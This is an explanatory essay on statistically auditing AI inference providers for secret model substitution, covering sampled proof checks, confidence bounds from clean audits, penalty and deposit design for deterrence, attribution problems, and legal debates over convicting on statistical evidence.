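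They tried this once on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose computation had 163 chunks. The provider had to prove three of the 161 chunks between the first and last. Producing the proof took 21 minutes and checking it took 46 seconds. If exactly one of the 161 chunks was false, the chance of selecting it was 3/161, or 1.86 per cent. Selecting 20 chunks would raise the chance to 12.4 per cent. With three chunks each time, it would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to reach a 50 per cent chance of selecting the false chunk at least once, and 160 to reach 95 per cent, but the overdose answer would probably be audited once at most.

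The 1.86 per cent figure applies when only one chunk is false. If 80 of the 161 chunks were false, three samples would hit at least one of them 87.5 per cent of the time. A provider that skipped most of the computation to save money would normally leave many false chunks, because leaving only one would mean doing nearly all the work correctly and saving little. The low figure is therefore more worrying for sabotage of a particular answer than for cost-cutting. Lim and Yong don't claim that an attacker could produce every false answer by corrupting just one chunk.

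An auditor could overcount checks when one proof covers several requests. On a smaller model, combining 12 requests in one proof reduced the proving time per request from 99 to 15 seconds. But all 12 requests share one random selection, so the auditor has made one independent check, not 12.

A verifier can also save effort by concentrating on the parts of the model that matter most. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital workstation that sends a clinical record to a cloud service and receives a diagnosis with a commitment. The workstation then challenges the provider on the layers that most affect the output. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of accepting a wrong answer depends on how the verifier draws its challenges. A provider that could predict which layers the verifier favours could tamper with the others.

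Xia and colleagues tested a similar idea on training records. If an auditor selects ten of 200 steps uniformly, the chance of finding at least one false step is 5 per cent if there is one, 23 per cent if there are five and 41 per cent if there are ten. Their auditor instead takes most of its sample from steps whose reported values look unusual. When the provider had used the wrong learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the number of checks needed for a 90 per cent chance of finding a false step fell from 74 to 19. When the provider had skipped updates, the number fell to 33 in one run but rose to 92 in the other two. Targeting unusual records can therefore take more checks than uniform selection when the violation doesn't look unusual. The provider also writes the records, so it could make false ones look ordinary.

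### What a clean audit rules out

The calculations so far assume a given amount of cheating. An auditor whose checks have all passed needs to know how much cheating could remain. The Bounded Divergence theorem in Zhou's preprint *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (March 2026) bounds this amount for replay.

Let *p* be the share of requests on which replay would fail. The probability that *n* independent checks all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor chooses a small probability α, such as 0.01, and rules out any value of *p* for which a clean audit would be less likely than α. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = α, so

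*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With α at 0.01, the auditor can state with 99 per cent confidence that *p* is no higher than this limit. The limit is about 8.8 per cent after 50 clean checks, 4.5 per cent after 100, 2.3 per cent after 200 and 0.9 per cent after 500. This is a standard result in statistics, so it doesn't matter much that the paper is a preprint. Zhou calls the result a safety certificate, which is more questionable because *p* includes only the failures that the test can detect.

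Zhou's basic test compares the characters in two outputs. Honest replays of prose vary so much that Zhou sets the passing mark at only a 10 per cent match. Outputs from different providers matched by 11.4 per cent on average, which is above the passing mark, although Zhou describes it as well below. A wrong model could therefore often pass. Zhou also proposes combining four measures of similarity, which should help. But a test of overall similarity could still easily miss a change from "5 mg" to "50 mg", which adds only one character to a long answer.

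When checks detect only a fraction *d* of violations, a clean audit limits *a*·*d*, so the auditor has to divide that limit by *d* to bound *a*, the share of requests in violation. The weakest detection rate that Guo and colleagues found for a smaller model was 42 per cent. At that rate, the provider could still have cheated on up to 2.2 per cent of requests after 500 clean checks. Their weakest rate for 8-bit versions was 1.3 per cent, at which the same checks could miss a provider using an 8-bit version for up to about 70 per cent of requests.

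### When the limit is wrong or misleading

The formula assumes that the auditor draws its checks from the same mix of requests as real use. Suppose the provider sends every question that lists more than 20 medicines to a cheap model, because long questions cost more to process. These make up 5 per cent of the pharmacists' questions. The auditor writes 500 test questions, none of which mentions more than five medicines, and every check passes. The formula gives a limit of 0.9 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, but the provider is sending 5 per cent of real questions to the cheap model. Another 5,000 short test questions would lower the limit but still not detect this.

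Drawing the checks from the pharmacists' real questions fixes this error, but the result can still mislead. Suppose the cheap model answers every question about patients on more than 20 medicines, and these long questions make up 200 of the year's 100,000, or 0.2 per cent. The chance that 500 random checks include none of them is 0.998^500, or about 37 per cent. If the audit is clean, the limit of 0.9 per cent is correct for the year as a whole, even though the cheap model answered all the long questions. An auditor who suspected this could sample those questions separately and would soon find the problem. But an auditor can't sample a category nobody has thought of, for instance if the provider's software switches models whenever a question contains a particular phrase.

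The checks must also be independent. A provider might substitute a cheaper model only on weekday mornings, when demand is highest. If the auditor makes all 500 checks on a Sunday, they reveal a lot about that Sunday but almost nothing about the rest of the week. A clean audit in June also doesn't prevent the provider from starting to cheat in July.

The third assumption is that the provider cannot tell checks from real requests. In Guo and colleagues' system, the auditor reveals its identity after each answer, so it would presumably need a steady supply of new accounts. The hospital could avoid this problem by waiting until the answers arrive and then choosing which of its pharmacists' questions to check. Every answer already comes with a commitment, so the provider has no separate test requests to recognise, and the sample has the same mix of questions as real use. But the provider must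 keep its records for longer, and an outside auditor may see patients' data.

### Habits and single answers

Even if the hospital checked 3,000 of its 100,000 answers, the sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including the overdose answer. Sampling therefore gives good evidence of how a provider usually behaves but poor evidence about any one answer.

The commitments can still help in the overdose case. If the provider has kept the record, the hospital can demand a check of that answer instead of waiting for it to be randomly selected. At the detection rates Guo and colleagues measured, the check would have a fair to very good chance of exposing a smaller model. A pass would be only weak evidence that the provider had not used an 8-bit version.

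Nobody yet knows how well sampled verification would work on commercial services, because nearly all of these detection rates come from systems that researchers ran themselves, with violations they introduced. Karvonen and colleagues include a small case study of companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, but it used only temperature-zero requests. They also cite two real incidents. Moonshot AI tested companies that serve its Kimi K2 model and found that some were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to its own service in how the model used tools. Anthropic disclosed that a fault had degraded its answers for weeks before anyone found it. Large deviations do happen, sometimes by accident, but we can't tell from these incidents what share of requests providers deliberately mishandle.

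The most important missing measurements are that share and whether violations cluster in certain kinds of request or at certain times. The papers also lack detection rates against commercial providers that know about the audits and adapt to them. It would be easier to measure how often honest providers trigger flags as their hardware and software change, and how often they fail to produce a record on request. A willing provider could do both by running one of these schemes on live traffic for several months and publishing the results.

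## When incomplete detection still deters

An auditor can calculate what penalty would make substitution unprofitable without knowing how often providers do it. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that offenders weigh what an offence earns against its expected cost, the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. A rare heavy penalty can therefore deter as well as a frequent light one. It is also cheaper for the authorities, because catching people takes staff and equipment, while raising a fine costs very little.

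Suppose the hospital's provider saves 2 cents each time it answers with a cheaper model. In the earlier audit of 300 answers, any substitute had a 0.3 per cent chance of being caught. If the contract charges more than $6.67 for each substituted answer the auditor finds, the average penalty per substitute exceeds the 2 cents saved, so substitution is unprofitable even though the audit misses most substitutes.

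This assumes that the provider cares only about its average profit. A smaller penalty would deter a provider that dislikes risk, but deterring one that likes risk would take a larger penalty. Becker also showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its severity, so heavy fines can't always make up for rare checks.

### How large the penalty must be

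Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance that the violator is penalized. A violator that keeps the gain even when penalized makes *g* − *pF* on average, which is negative only if the penalty-to-gain ratio, *F*/*g*, is above 1/*p*. A violator that loses the gain when penalized makes (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average, so the ratio only has to be above (1 − *p*)/*p* for this to be negative.

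The two thresholds always differ by 1, because forfeiting the gain is a loss equal to the gain. This difference hardly matters when detection is rare, but at a 50 per cent chance of detection, forfeiture halves the required penalty.

Lim and Yong apply the first formula to their 70-billion-parameter model, where the provider proves three randomly chosen chunks out of 161. Xia and colleagues apply the second to training records, where the auditor checks ten steps out of 200. The table gives both thresholds for each case.

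| Violation | Chance of detection | Ratio if the violator keeps the gain | Ratio if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false chunk, every request audited | 1.86% | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| One false chunk, one request in ten audited | 0.186% | 537 | 536 |
| One false training step | 5.0% | 20 | 19 |
| Five false training steps | 22.8% | 4.38 | 3.38 |
| Ten false training steps | 40.9% | 2.45 | 1.45 |

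Lim and Yong call their figures illustrations, not a schedule of deposits. A ratio of 537 can still mean a small penalty, because it multiplies a gain that may be tiny. A provider that falsified one chunk would still do nearly all the computation. If that saved a hundredth of a cent, a penalty of about 5 cents would be enough. The ratio becomes a serious obstacle when the gain comes from something other than saved computation, such as a competitor paying the provider to corrupt an answer.

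The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose every false training step earns the provider the same amount, and the penalty is a single fixed sum. If the provider loses its gains when caught, the sum has to be 19 times the gain from one step to deter one false step, but only 14.5 times to deter ten. If it keeps its gains, the required sum rises from 20 times for one false step to 24.5 times for ten and 200 times when every step is false, because the total gain grows with each false step but the chance of detection can't go above 100 per cent. Charging separately for each false step avoids this. The auditor has a 5 per cent chance of checking any given step, so a charge of just over 20 times the gain for each false step found is enough, however many steps are false.

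### Deposits that shrink with each penalty

Xia and colleagues' calculation covers a single decision to cheat and explicitly leaves out repeated dealings. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, argue that this omission can make a service look safer than it is. They study networks in which providers of model answers deposit cryptocurrency. The network rechecks a random share of the work and takes a fraction of the remaining deposit each time it finds cheating.

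Suppose a provider earns $1 a round and saves 25 cents by cheating. The network checks 1 per cent of rounds and takes 20 per cent of the deposit when it finds a violation. With a deposit of $125, the expected penalty for cheating once is 0.01 × 0.2 × $125, or 25 cents, which equals the saving. But after one penalty the deposit is $100 and the expected penalty falls to 20 cents. After five penalties it is about 8 cents, while the saving is still 25 cents a round, so a provider that keeps cheating comes out ahead.

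Shang and colleagues derive the deposit that prevents this. Let *c* be the chance of a check, α the fraction taken, *S* the initial deposit and Δ the saving per round. Let δ be the value of the next round relative to the current one, which depends mostly on how likely the provider is to stay in business with the network. Deterring a single violation requires *c*α*S* ≥ Δ, but deterring steady cheating requires

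*c*α*S* ≥ Δ(1 + δ*c*α/(1 − δ)).

The extra term grows with δ because a provider that expects to stay has longer to profit from its reduced deposit. In the example, the deposit must rise from $125 to about $130 if δ is 0.95, and to about $175 if δ is 0.995. As δ approaches 1, the required deposit grows without limit.

According to Shang and colleagues, three existing designs (EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS) pass the test for one violation but would let steady cheaters earn 1.5 to 8 per cent more than honest providers. They calculated these percentages from a formula rather than by observing providers, and the percentages appear too high. For Sertn AVS, they assume that the network checks 0.5 per cent of rounds and takes 10 per cent of the deposit, and that cheating saves 15 to 25 per cent of revenue. If the deposit is just large enough to pass the test for one violation, the formula gives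 a profit of 0.14 to 0.24 per cent, about a tenth of the reported 1.5 to 2.5 per cent.

The actual deposits may also be large enough to deter cheating. Shang and colleagues put them at 1,000 to 10,000 times a provider's revenue per request, while their condition requires only about 505 times that revenue for Sertn AVS at a δ of 0.95, even with the larger saving. The objection is therefore a sound warning about penalty design, but it doesn't show that cheating is profitable on these three networks.

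Shang and colleagues propose three changes. The network would check a provider more often when its answers, response times or disagreements with other providers looked suspicious. It would take a larger fraction of the deposit from providers with a worse record. It would also keep the deposit at risk for some time after a provider asked to withdraw, so that a provider could not cheat heavily and then leave.

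In simulations, these changes reduced the profit from cheating but did not always remove it. Under settings that deliberately weakened the initial penalty, the most profitable steady cheating earned 6.2 per cent instead of 13.6. It still earned about 2.9 per cent when the initial penalty was 20 per cent of the deposit, but earned nothing when the penalty was 30 per cent. The simulated network checked at least a fifth of all rounds, far more than the existing designs do. The mathematical guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate above a chosen minimum. In the cases reported, however, none of the simulated providers with more varied strategies made a profit once the initial penalty was high enough.

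A simpler rule would take the whole deposit at the first detected offence and end the relationship, so the provider would also lose its future revenue. With a 1 per cent chance of a check and δ at 0.95, an honest provider's expected revenue is worth 20 rounds' pay, while a persistent cheat's is worth 16.8. But a single false flag would also cost an honest provider its deposit and future revenue, which is why Shang and colleagues prefer partial penalties. A contract could instead keep the expected penalty from shrinking by charging a fixed amount per violation or requiring the provider to top up its deposit before continuing.

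### Several possible culprits

So far, the auditor has known whom to punish. But if the hospital buys through a reseller, it may find a substituted answer without knowing whether the reseller or the provider made the switch. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study this problem for cyberattacks between states. Uncertainty about the culprit lowers the expected penalty, and they show that it also makes each suspect's behaviour depend on the others'.

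Their model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of which has an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees evidence that may suggest an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender benefits from retaliating against the right party and loses from retaliating against the wrong one, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough who attacked. Each attacker weighs what it would gain from an attack against how much the attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation.

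When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any detected attack and the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics, where, according to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses. North Korea's record of cyberattacks made it a convenient suspect. Similarly, a reseller with a reputation for swapping models could make it safer for the provider behind it to swap them too.

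Better detection can make matters worse. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who is responsible. It misses a third of the attacks from each country. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while half of the detected Saudi attacks look Israeli and half are unmistakably Saudi. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has about a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates after every attack it detects.

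Suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, only 38 per cent of the attacks that look Saudi would really be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after them. Saudi Arabia then starts to attack at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence that they are Israeli drops to about 62 per cent, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

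The paper proves that some improvements always strengthen deterrence, or at least never weaken it:

- reducing false alarms;
- detecting more attacks, if the new evidence doesn't lead the defender to punish anyone else;
- missing an attack entirely instead of attributing it to the wrong party;
- detecting more attacks without changing how well the defender can tell the attackers apart.

Adding a source of conclusive evidence can also weaken deterrence when the existing evidence is already strong enough to act on. Suppose the United States suspects North Korea because an attack comes from North Korean servers, and then learns of a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code in the attack would prove North Korea was responsible, but not finding it makes the server evidence look weaker. In the paper's numerical example, the United States becomes less willing to act on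 the servers alone, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. An auditor who adds hardware attestation to a fingerprint test could face the same problem if a fingerprint match without an attestation record starts to seem too weak to pursue.

The problem in the North Korean example arises because the defender decides what to do after seeing the evidence. If it could commit in advance to treating both kinds of evidence alike, finding the code would leave it no worse off. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender that can commit to the best policy in advance faces fewer attacks from every attacker. That policy may involve less retaliation after very ambiguous evidence, because when attacks are rarer, a larger share of apparent attacks are false alarms. A hospital or regulator can make such a commitment by publishing a schedule of penalties.

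Baliga and colleagues find that giving the defender a milder form of retaliation can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it where it would otherwise have retaliated severely. Matching the consequence to the strength of the evidence could have the same effect, since a regulator that can always open an inquiry may impose fewer fines. Inquiries that uncover better evidence could make up for this, but the model doesn't include such a stage.

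### Where penalties lose their force

A penalty can't take more than the violator has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a small provider has assets of $50,000, gains $1,000 by cheating and has a 1 per cent chance of detection. Deterrence requires a penalty above $100,000, but the provider can lose at most $50,000. Raising the fine beyond that amount would have no effect, but a $50,000 fine would be enough if the chance of detection rose above 2 per cent.

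A deposit at least guarantees that the money is there, but honest providers have to lock up capital too, which may exclude small firms. Cancelling the contract doesn't require the provider to have any assets, but it only deters a provider that expects to earn something from future business and can't come back under a new name.

Some providers break their promises without knowing it. If a software update starts sending a hospital's questions to the wrong model, a fine for deliberate substitution won't prevent it, because nobody decided to do it. Strict penalties could still encourage the provider to monitor its own systems, which would help with faults it can find easily but do little about those its tests miss.

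Other penalties are not enforced in practice, because a hospital that depends on a provider may prefer a quiet apology to a dispute, and a regulator may not want to shut down a service that thousands of people use. If the authorities punish only half the violations they find, the required ratio doubles, so Lim and Yong's 537 becomes about 1,073. Lim and Yong add that their condition fails entirely in some cases, such as when the provider controls the register of approved models or can miss deadlines for producing proofs without consequence.

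Punishing honest providers also weakens deterrence, because it makes honesty less rewarding. If a test flags honest providers with probability *q*, an honest provider's average penalty is *qF*. If violators keep their gain even when caught, cheating is then unprofitable only if *F*/*g* is above 1/(*p* − *q*). Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the test's power and its false-positive rate, and a test that flagged everyone equally often would not deter cheating.

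The same audit of 300 answers, with violators that substitute 1 per cent of their answers, shows how much the choice of threshold matters.

| Rule for imposing the penalty | Violators punished | Honest providers punished | Smallest penalty that deters | Average cost to an honest provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 96% | 26% | 1.42 times the gain | 37% of the gain |
| At least three flags | 64% | 0.4% | 1.57 times the gain | 0.6% of the gain |

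Waiting for three flags lets a third more of the violators escape, but the penalty has to be only about a tenth larger, and honest providers lose about a sixtieth as much on average. A less powerful test with few false positives can therefore be the better choice for deterrence alone, although whether it is fair to punish anyone on statistical evidence is a separate question. But an honest provider whose hardware keeps triggering false flags may pay the penalty every year and eventually decide that it might as well cheat.

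### Evidence from taxes and workplaces

The AI researchers calculated deterrence but didn't measure it. Xia and colleagues say explicitly that they did not measure it in their experiments, and the violators in Shang and colleagues' simulations were programs following strategies the researchers had chosen. The best available evidence on whether checks change behaviour comes from other fields, where authorities have assigned audits or inspections at random.

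*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the clearest experiments on deterrence, in which Danish tax authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. They later sent some of the taxpayers letters warning of a possible audit. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Evasion was already very low on income that employers and banks reported separately, which suggests that independent records can matter more than the threat of an audit.

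An earlier experiment in Minnesota had less consistent results. The state told some taxpayers in advance that it would closely examine their returns. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) found that low- and middle-income taxpayers who were told this reported more income than a comparison group, but high-income taxpayers reported less. Wealthy taxpayers and their advisers may have treated the audit as a negotiation and started with a low offer. Large model providers also have lawyers and technical experts, so they may respond more like the wealthy taxpayers.

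The prospect of an audit also changed conduct in public works. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. The government told some of them beforehand that it would audit their projects, which raised the chance of an audit from about 4 per cent to certainty. The announcement reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from a little under 30 per cent. A good deal of money still went missing, so a high chance of inspection is not enough if officials doubt that serious penalties will follow.

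Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied random workplace inspections in dangerous California industries in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces compared with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. This is good evidence that random inspections can improve safety, but it doesn't show that fear of a penalty was the reason. Inspectors also point out hazards that managers hadn't noticed, and similar feedback would help providers that break their promises by accident.

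These studies make it plausible that random audits would influence model providers, but they don't test detection rates as low as those in the AI calculations. The Indonesian audits were certain, and the Danish letters warned of either a 50% or a 100% chance of an audit. A likely small fine and an extremely unlikely large one can both have an expected penalty of 2 cents, but a provider may ignore the unlikely one.

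A large buyer could test this. A health service that contracts with dozens of providers could tell each one that it will check 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of its answers, assigning the rates at random and keeping the penalty for each detected substitution the same. It would then need to check a separate sample more thoroughly to measure substitution in each group. If the group with the lowest announced rate substituted no less than providers that faced no audits, the penalty-to-gain ratio would be a poor guide to deterrence at that rate, even with a large fine.

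## Whether a statistical match justifies blaming a particular party

A regulator that fines every provider its test flags may deter substitution but also punish some providers that did nothing wrong. Any flagged provider can object that the evidence doesn't show that it, in particular, cheated. Whether that objection succeeds depends partly on the probability that a flagged provider cheated, which can be close to 50% even when the test is fairly good. It also depends on whether a high probability is ever enough for a verdict, which legal scholars and philosophers have long disputed.

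### What one flag is worth

Suppose that one provider in ten cheats by sending a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. A test flags 69 per cent of the cheats and 6.9 per cent of the honest providers, the rates found in trials of *API-TAIL*, the fingerprint test that allows for honest differences in settings. Among 1,000 providers, the test would flag 69 of the 100 cheats and about 62 of the 900 honest ones, so the probability that a flagged provider is a cheat is 69/131, or about 53 per cent.

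Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds. Before the test, the odds of cheating are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of 10, which is the test's power divided by its false-positive rate. One flag raises the odds to 10 to 9. A second, independent flag raises them to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 per cent.

In the trials, the 6.9 per cent rate came from one honest service running the model Gemma, and the 69 per cent rate came from long answers by the model Qwen. In that Qwen trial, the test flagged each ordinary honest service at most 0.2 per cent of the time. With that false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio is 345 and a single flag makes cheating 97 per cent likely. An expert witness could therefore put the probability of cheating at 53 or 97 per cent, depending on which honest services the accused provider resembles.

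The probability also depends on how common cheating is.

| Share of providers that cheat | After one flag | After two independent flags | After two flags, if the same honest providers fail every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 43% |
| 1 in 3 | 83% | 98% | 78% |

The last column shows what can happen when flags are not independent. Two flags are independent only if an honest provider that has failed one test is no more likely than other honest providers to fail the next. Repeated runs of one method are seldom independent, because whatever caused the first false flag is usually still there. For example, one service in the API-TAIL trials openly adds its own system prompt to customers' questions, and it failed 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones.

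The column shows the extreme case in which 6.9 per cent of honest providers fail every test and the others never fail. All 62 honest providers that failed the first test also fail the second, but only about 48 of the 100 cheats fail both. A second failure therefore lowers the probability that a provider is cheating from 53 to 43 per cent, because the test often misses cheats, while honest providers with unusual set-ups fail it every time.

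### When other sources also match

These calculations concern a provider that the auditor tested directly. An investigator who starts with a text, such as the dosing advice on the printed sheet, must choose from a list of models, and the true source may not be on it. With a simple limit on distance, Hu and colleagues found that 83.5 per cent of samples from unlisted models passed as a listed model, compared with 95 per cent of samples from listed ones. If the source was as likely to be off the list as on it, a match lowers the chance that it is off the list only from 50 to 47 per cent. With their improved filter, a match still leaves a 35 per cent chance that the source is off the list.

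*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) gives a similar example, in which a witness saw that a murderer was one-legged, left-handed, completely bald and extremely tall. The defendant, Mullins, has all four features, which occur together in only one man in ten million. But if there are a billion men in the world, about 100 match, so without other evidence the probability that Mullins is the killer is about 1 per cent.

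An open model creates the same problem, because many companies can run it. API-TAIL reports 21 services offering the same Qwen model on a single marketplace. Even if an investigator could prove that this model wrote the sheet and that one of those services produced it, each service would have less than a 5 per cent chance of being the source if all were equally likely.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

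Better evidence could raise any of these probabilities, but many lawyers and philosophers think that even a very high probability may not justify a verdict. This puzzle is known as the proof paradox. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses its two standard examples.

In the gatecrasher case, 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there. There is a 99 per cent chance that he got in without paying, yet it seems wrong to find against him for that reason alone. Most people would be willing to find against him based on a video that made his guilt equally likely.

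In the blue bus case, a bus injures someone. A witness who identifies buses correctly about 70 per cent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and a court can find against the company on her testimony. In another version there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. A court would usually refuse to find against the company, although the probability is the same.

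The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a Massachusetts case from 1945. The plaintiff could show only that a bus had caused her accident and that the defendant held the sole franchise to run a bus line on that street. The court thought that, at most, the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her. Enoch and Fisher write in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible even when it is as informative as evidence about the individual. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), however, a Michigan appeals court accepted evidence that a truck was yellow with a Hertz logo and that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks.

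### A causal link to the accused

Thomson suspects that people find the evidence in these cases lacking because it has no causal connection with what the defendant did. In her version, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and Red Cab runs six of the ten taxis in town. If a witness had seen a red taxi, it would have looked red to her because it was red. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of them drove so badly. If a red taxi with a drunk driver had crashed four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both accidents. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection with the accident.

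Thomson accepts some statistics as evidence about an individual case. Suppose a company's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, and a rejected applicant alleges discrimination. She counts these statistics as evidence about the applicant's case because an intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the rejection.

She requires a causal link because a verdict without one is correct only by luck. Someone who holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery will probably lose, but nobody can know from the odds alone that they will. A jury that convicts on similar odds may turn out to be right, but only as a gambler might be. A causal link, if it exists, guarantees the conclusion, though the jury doesn't have to be certain that the link exists. In a civil case, the jury only has to think it more likely than not that some fact guarantees the defendant's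 liability.

Thomson acknowledges that a witness can be less reliable than a statistic. A court that followed her could hold Red Cab liable based on testimony that made its responsibility 55 per cent likely, but not based on the fact that it ran 95 per cent of the taxis. Such a court would therefore make more mistakes than one that used both kinds of evidence.

### Whether honesty would have changed the verdict

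Enoch and colleagues use a different test, which they call sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if, had it been false, the court would probably not have made it. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70 per cent of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would have blamed it anyway.

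They then deny that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. Suppose you had to choose between two legal systems for your children to live under. One convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge, while the other has less impressive foundations but convicts fewer innocent people. They think it would be a kind of fetishism to choose the first, and Enoch develops the charge against legal epistemology more generally in a later co-written paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

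They instead distrust group statistics because of their effect on incentives, an argument they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict based on the share of gatecrashers in the crowd, and nearly everyone else is sneaking in, they will convict him whether he pays or not. The threat of punishment then gives him no reason to pay, however large the penalty, just as with a test that flags everyone equally often.

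This incentive-based account explains the gatecrasher case well, but it makes the objection to statistical evidence depend on circumstances. One person hardly affects the proportion of gatecrashers in a crowd of 1,000, whereas one provider in a market of three makes up a third of the group the statistic describes. Enoch and colleagues accept that their account gives courts no reason to refuse the evidence where using it doesn't weaken incentives, or where other practical benefits outweigh the damage to them.

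Michael Pardo thinks safety is the property that matters to the law. A finding is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend sensitivity against him and again doubt that such considerations should determine legal policy.

### Ruling out the alternatives

Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), disagrees with them about whether legal proof requires knowledge. She holds that it does, although in civil cases it may be enough to know that the defendant is probably liable. According to a review in Jotwell, an online legal journal, Moss thinks that knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant possibilities in which it is false. In John's case, the obvious possibility is that he was among the ten people who paid. The attendance figures make this unlikely but do not rule it out, whereas a video of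 him climbing the fence would.

Gardiner's *The Reasonable and the Relevant* develops a similar model of legal standards of proof, based on John Maynard Keynes's idea that evidence has weight as well as a balance. New evidence can make a claim less probable and still increase the weight of the evidence, because it settles open questions. For instance, inspecting a provider's configuration could address the possibility that it uses an unusual system prompt, while ten more runs of the same fingerprint test might not.

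The difficulty is deciding which possibilities are relevant. If a court must consider every conceivable error, it can never convict anyone, but if it can ignore unlikely ones, it might ignore the chance that John paid. Moss relies on a moral rule that people forming beliefs about someone should often keep in mind that the person may be an exception to a generalisation. *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* (Smartt, 2020) argues that Moss's account of legal proof depends on this rule and should be rejected. The rule is also harder to apply to a provider, because it is less clear that people owe a company the individual treatment they may owe John.

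### Going by the odds

Legal probabilists think that courts should assess evidence with probability theory, and many of them accept that a statistic alone can justify blame if the probability is high. They point out that a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time also provides statistical evidence, because we judge her by how often such witnesses are right. Courts that refuse good statistics make more mistakes, and those mistakes harm people.

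The usual objection is that a court that accepted 99 per cent as proof in the stadium case would have to find against all 1,000 spectators, including the ten who had paid. Probabilists can reply that 1,000 separate trials with 99 per cent reliable videos would also punish about ten innocent people. In the stadium case, however, the court knows that exactly ten of the defendants are innocent. It is hard to see why this should matter to those ten, although it may affect the public's respect for the court.

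A probabilist can also explain some of the discomfort without giving up the principle. When a plaintiff offers only a market share, the court may suspect that better evidence was available but didn't help the plaintiff's case. If so, the court has more to consider than the market share, and the probability is lower than 70 per cent. This explanation works less well when no other evidence could exist, as in Mrs Smith's case, where Thomson supposes there were no other witnesses.

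### Three kinds of evidence against one provider

Suppose the hospital sues its provider for substituting answers. Several kinds of evidence could each make substitution 92 per cent likely, but some would tie the substitution to the provider much more closely than others.

Suppose the evidence against the hospital's provider is a statistic about the market. An anonymous survey establishes that 92 of the 100 cheapest providers, including the hospital's among the 100, substitute answers, but it doesn't reveal which ones do. On Thomson's account, this is like Red Cab's share of the taxis, because nothing connects the other providers' conduct with this one's. A finding against the provider would not be sensitive, because the survey would look almost the same if this provider were honest. The survey also doesn't rule out that the provider is one of the eight honest ones. A probabilist could accept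 the evidence but would want to know why nobody had tested the provider itself, since an API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in service charges.

Two independent flags from a fingerprint test would be equally strong numerically. If the provider did substitute answers, the substitutes caused the flags, which gives Thomson the causal link she wants. The flags could also be evidence about the overdose, even though the auditor never tested that answer. A policy of sending some requests to a cheap model would explain both the flags and the overdose, as the driver's drunkenness explained both crashes. But the link between them is weaker if the provider uses the cheap model only for certain kinds of question.

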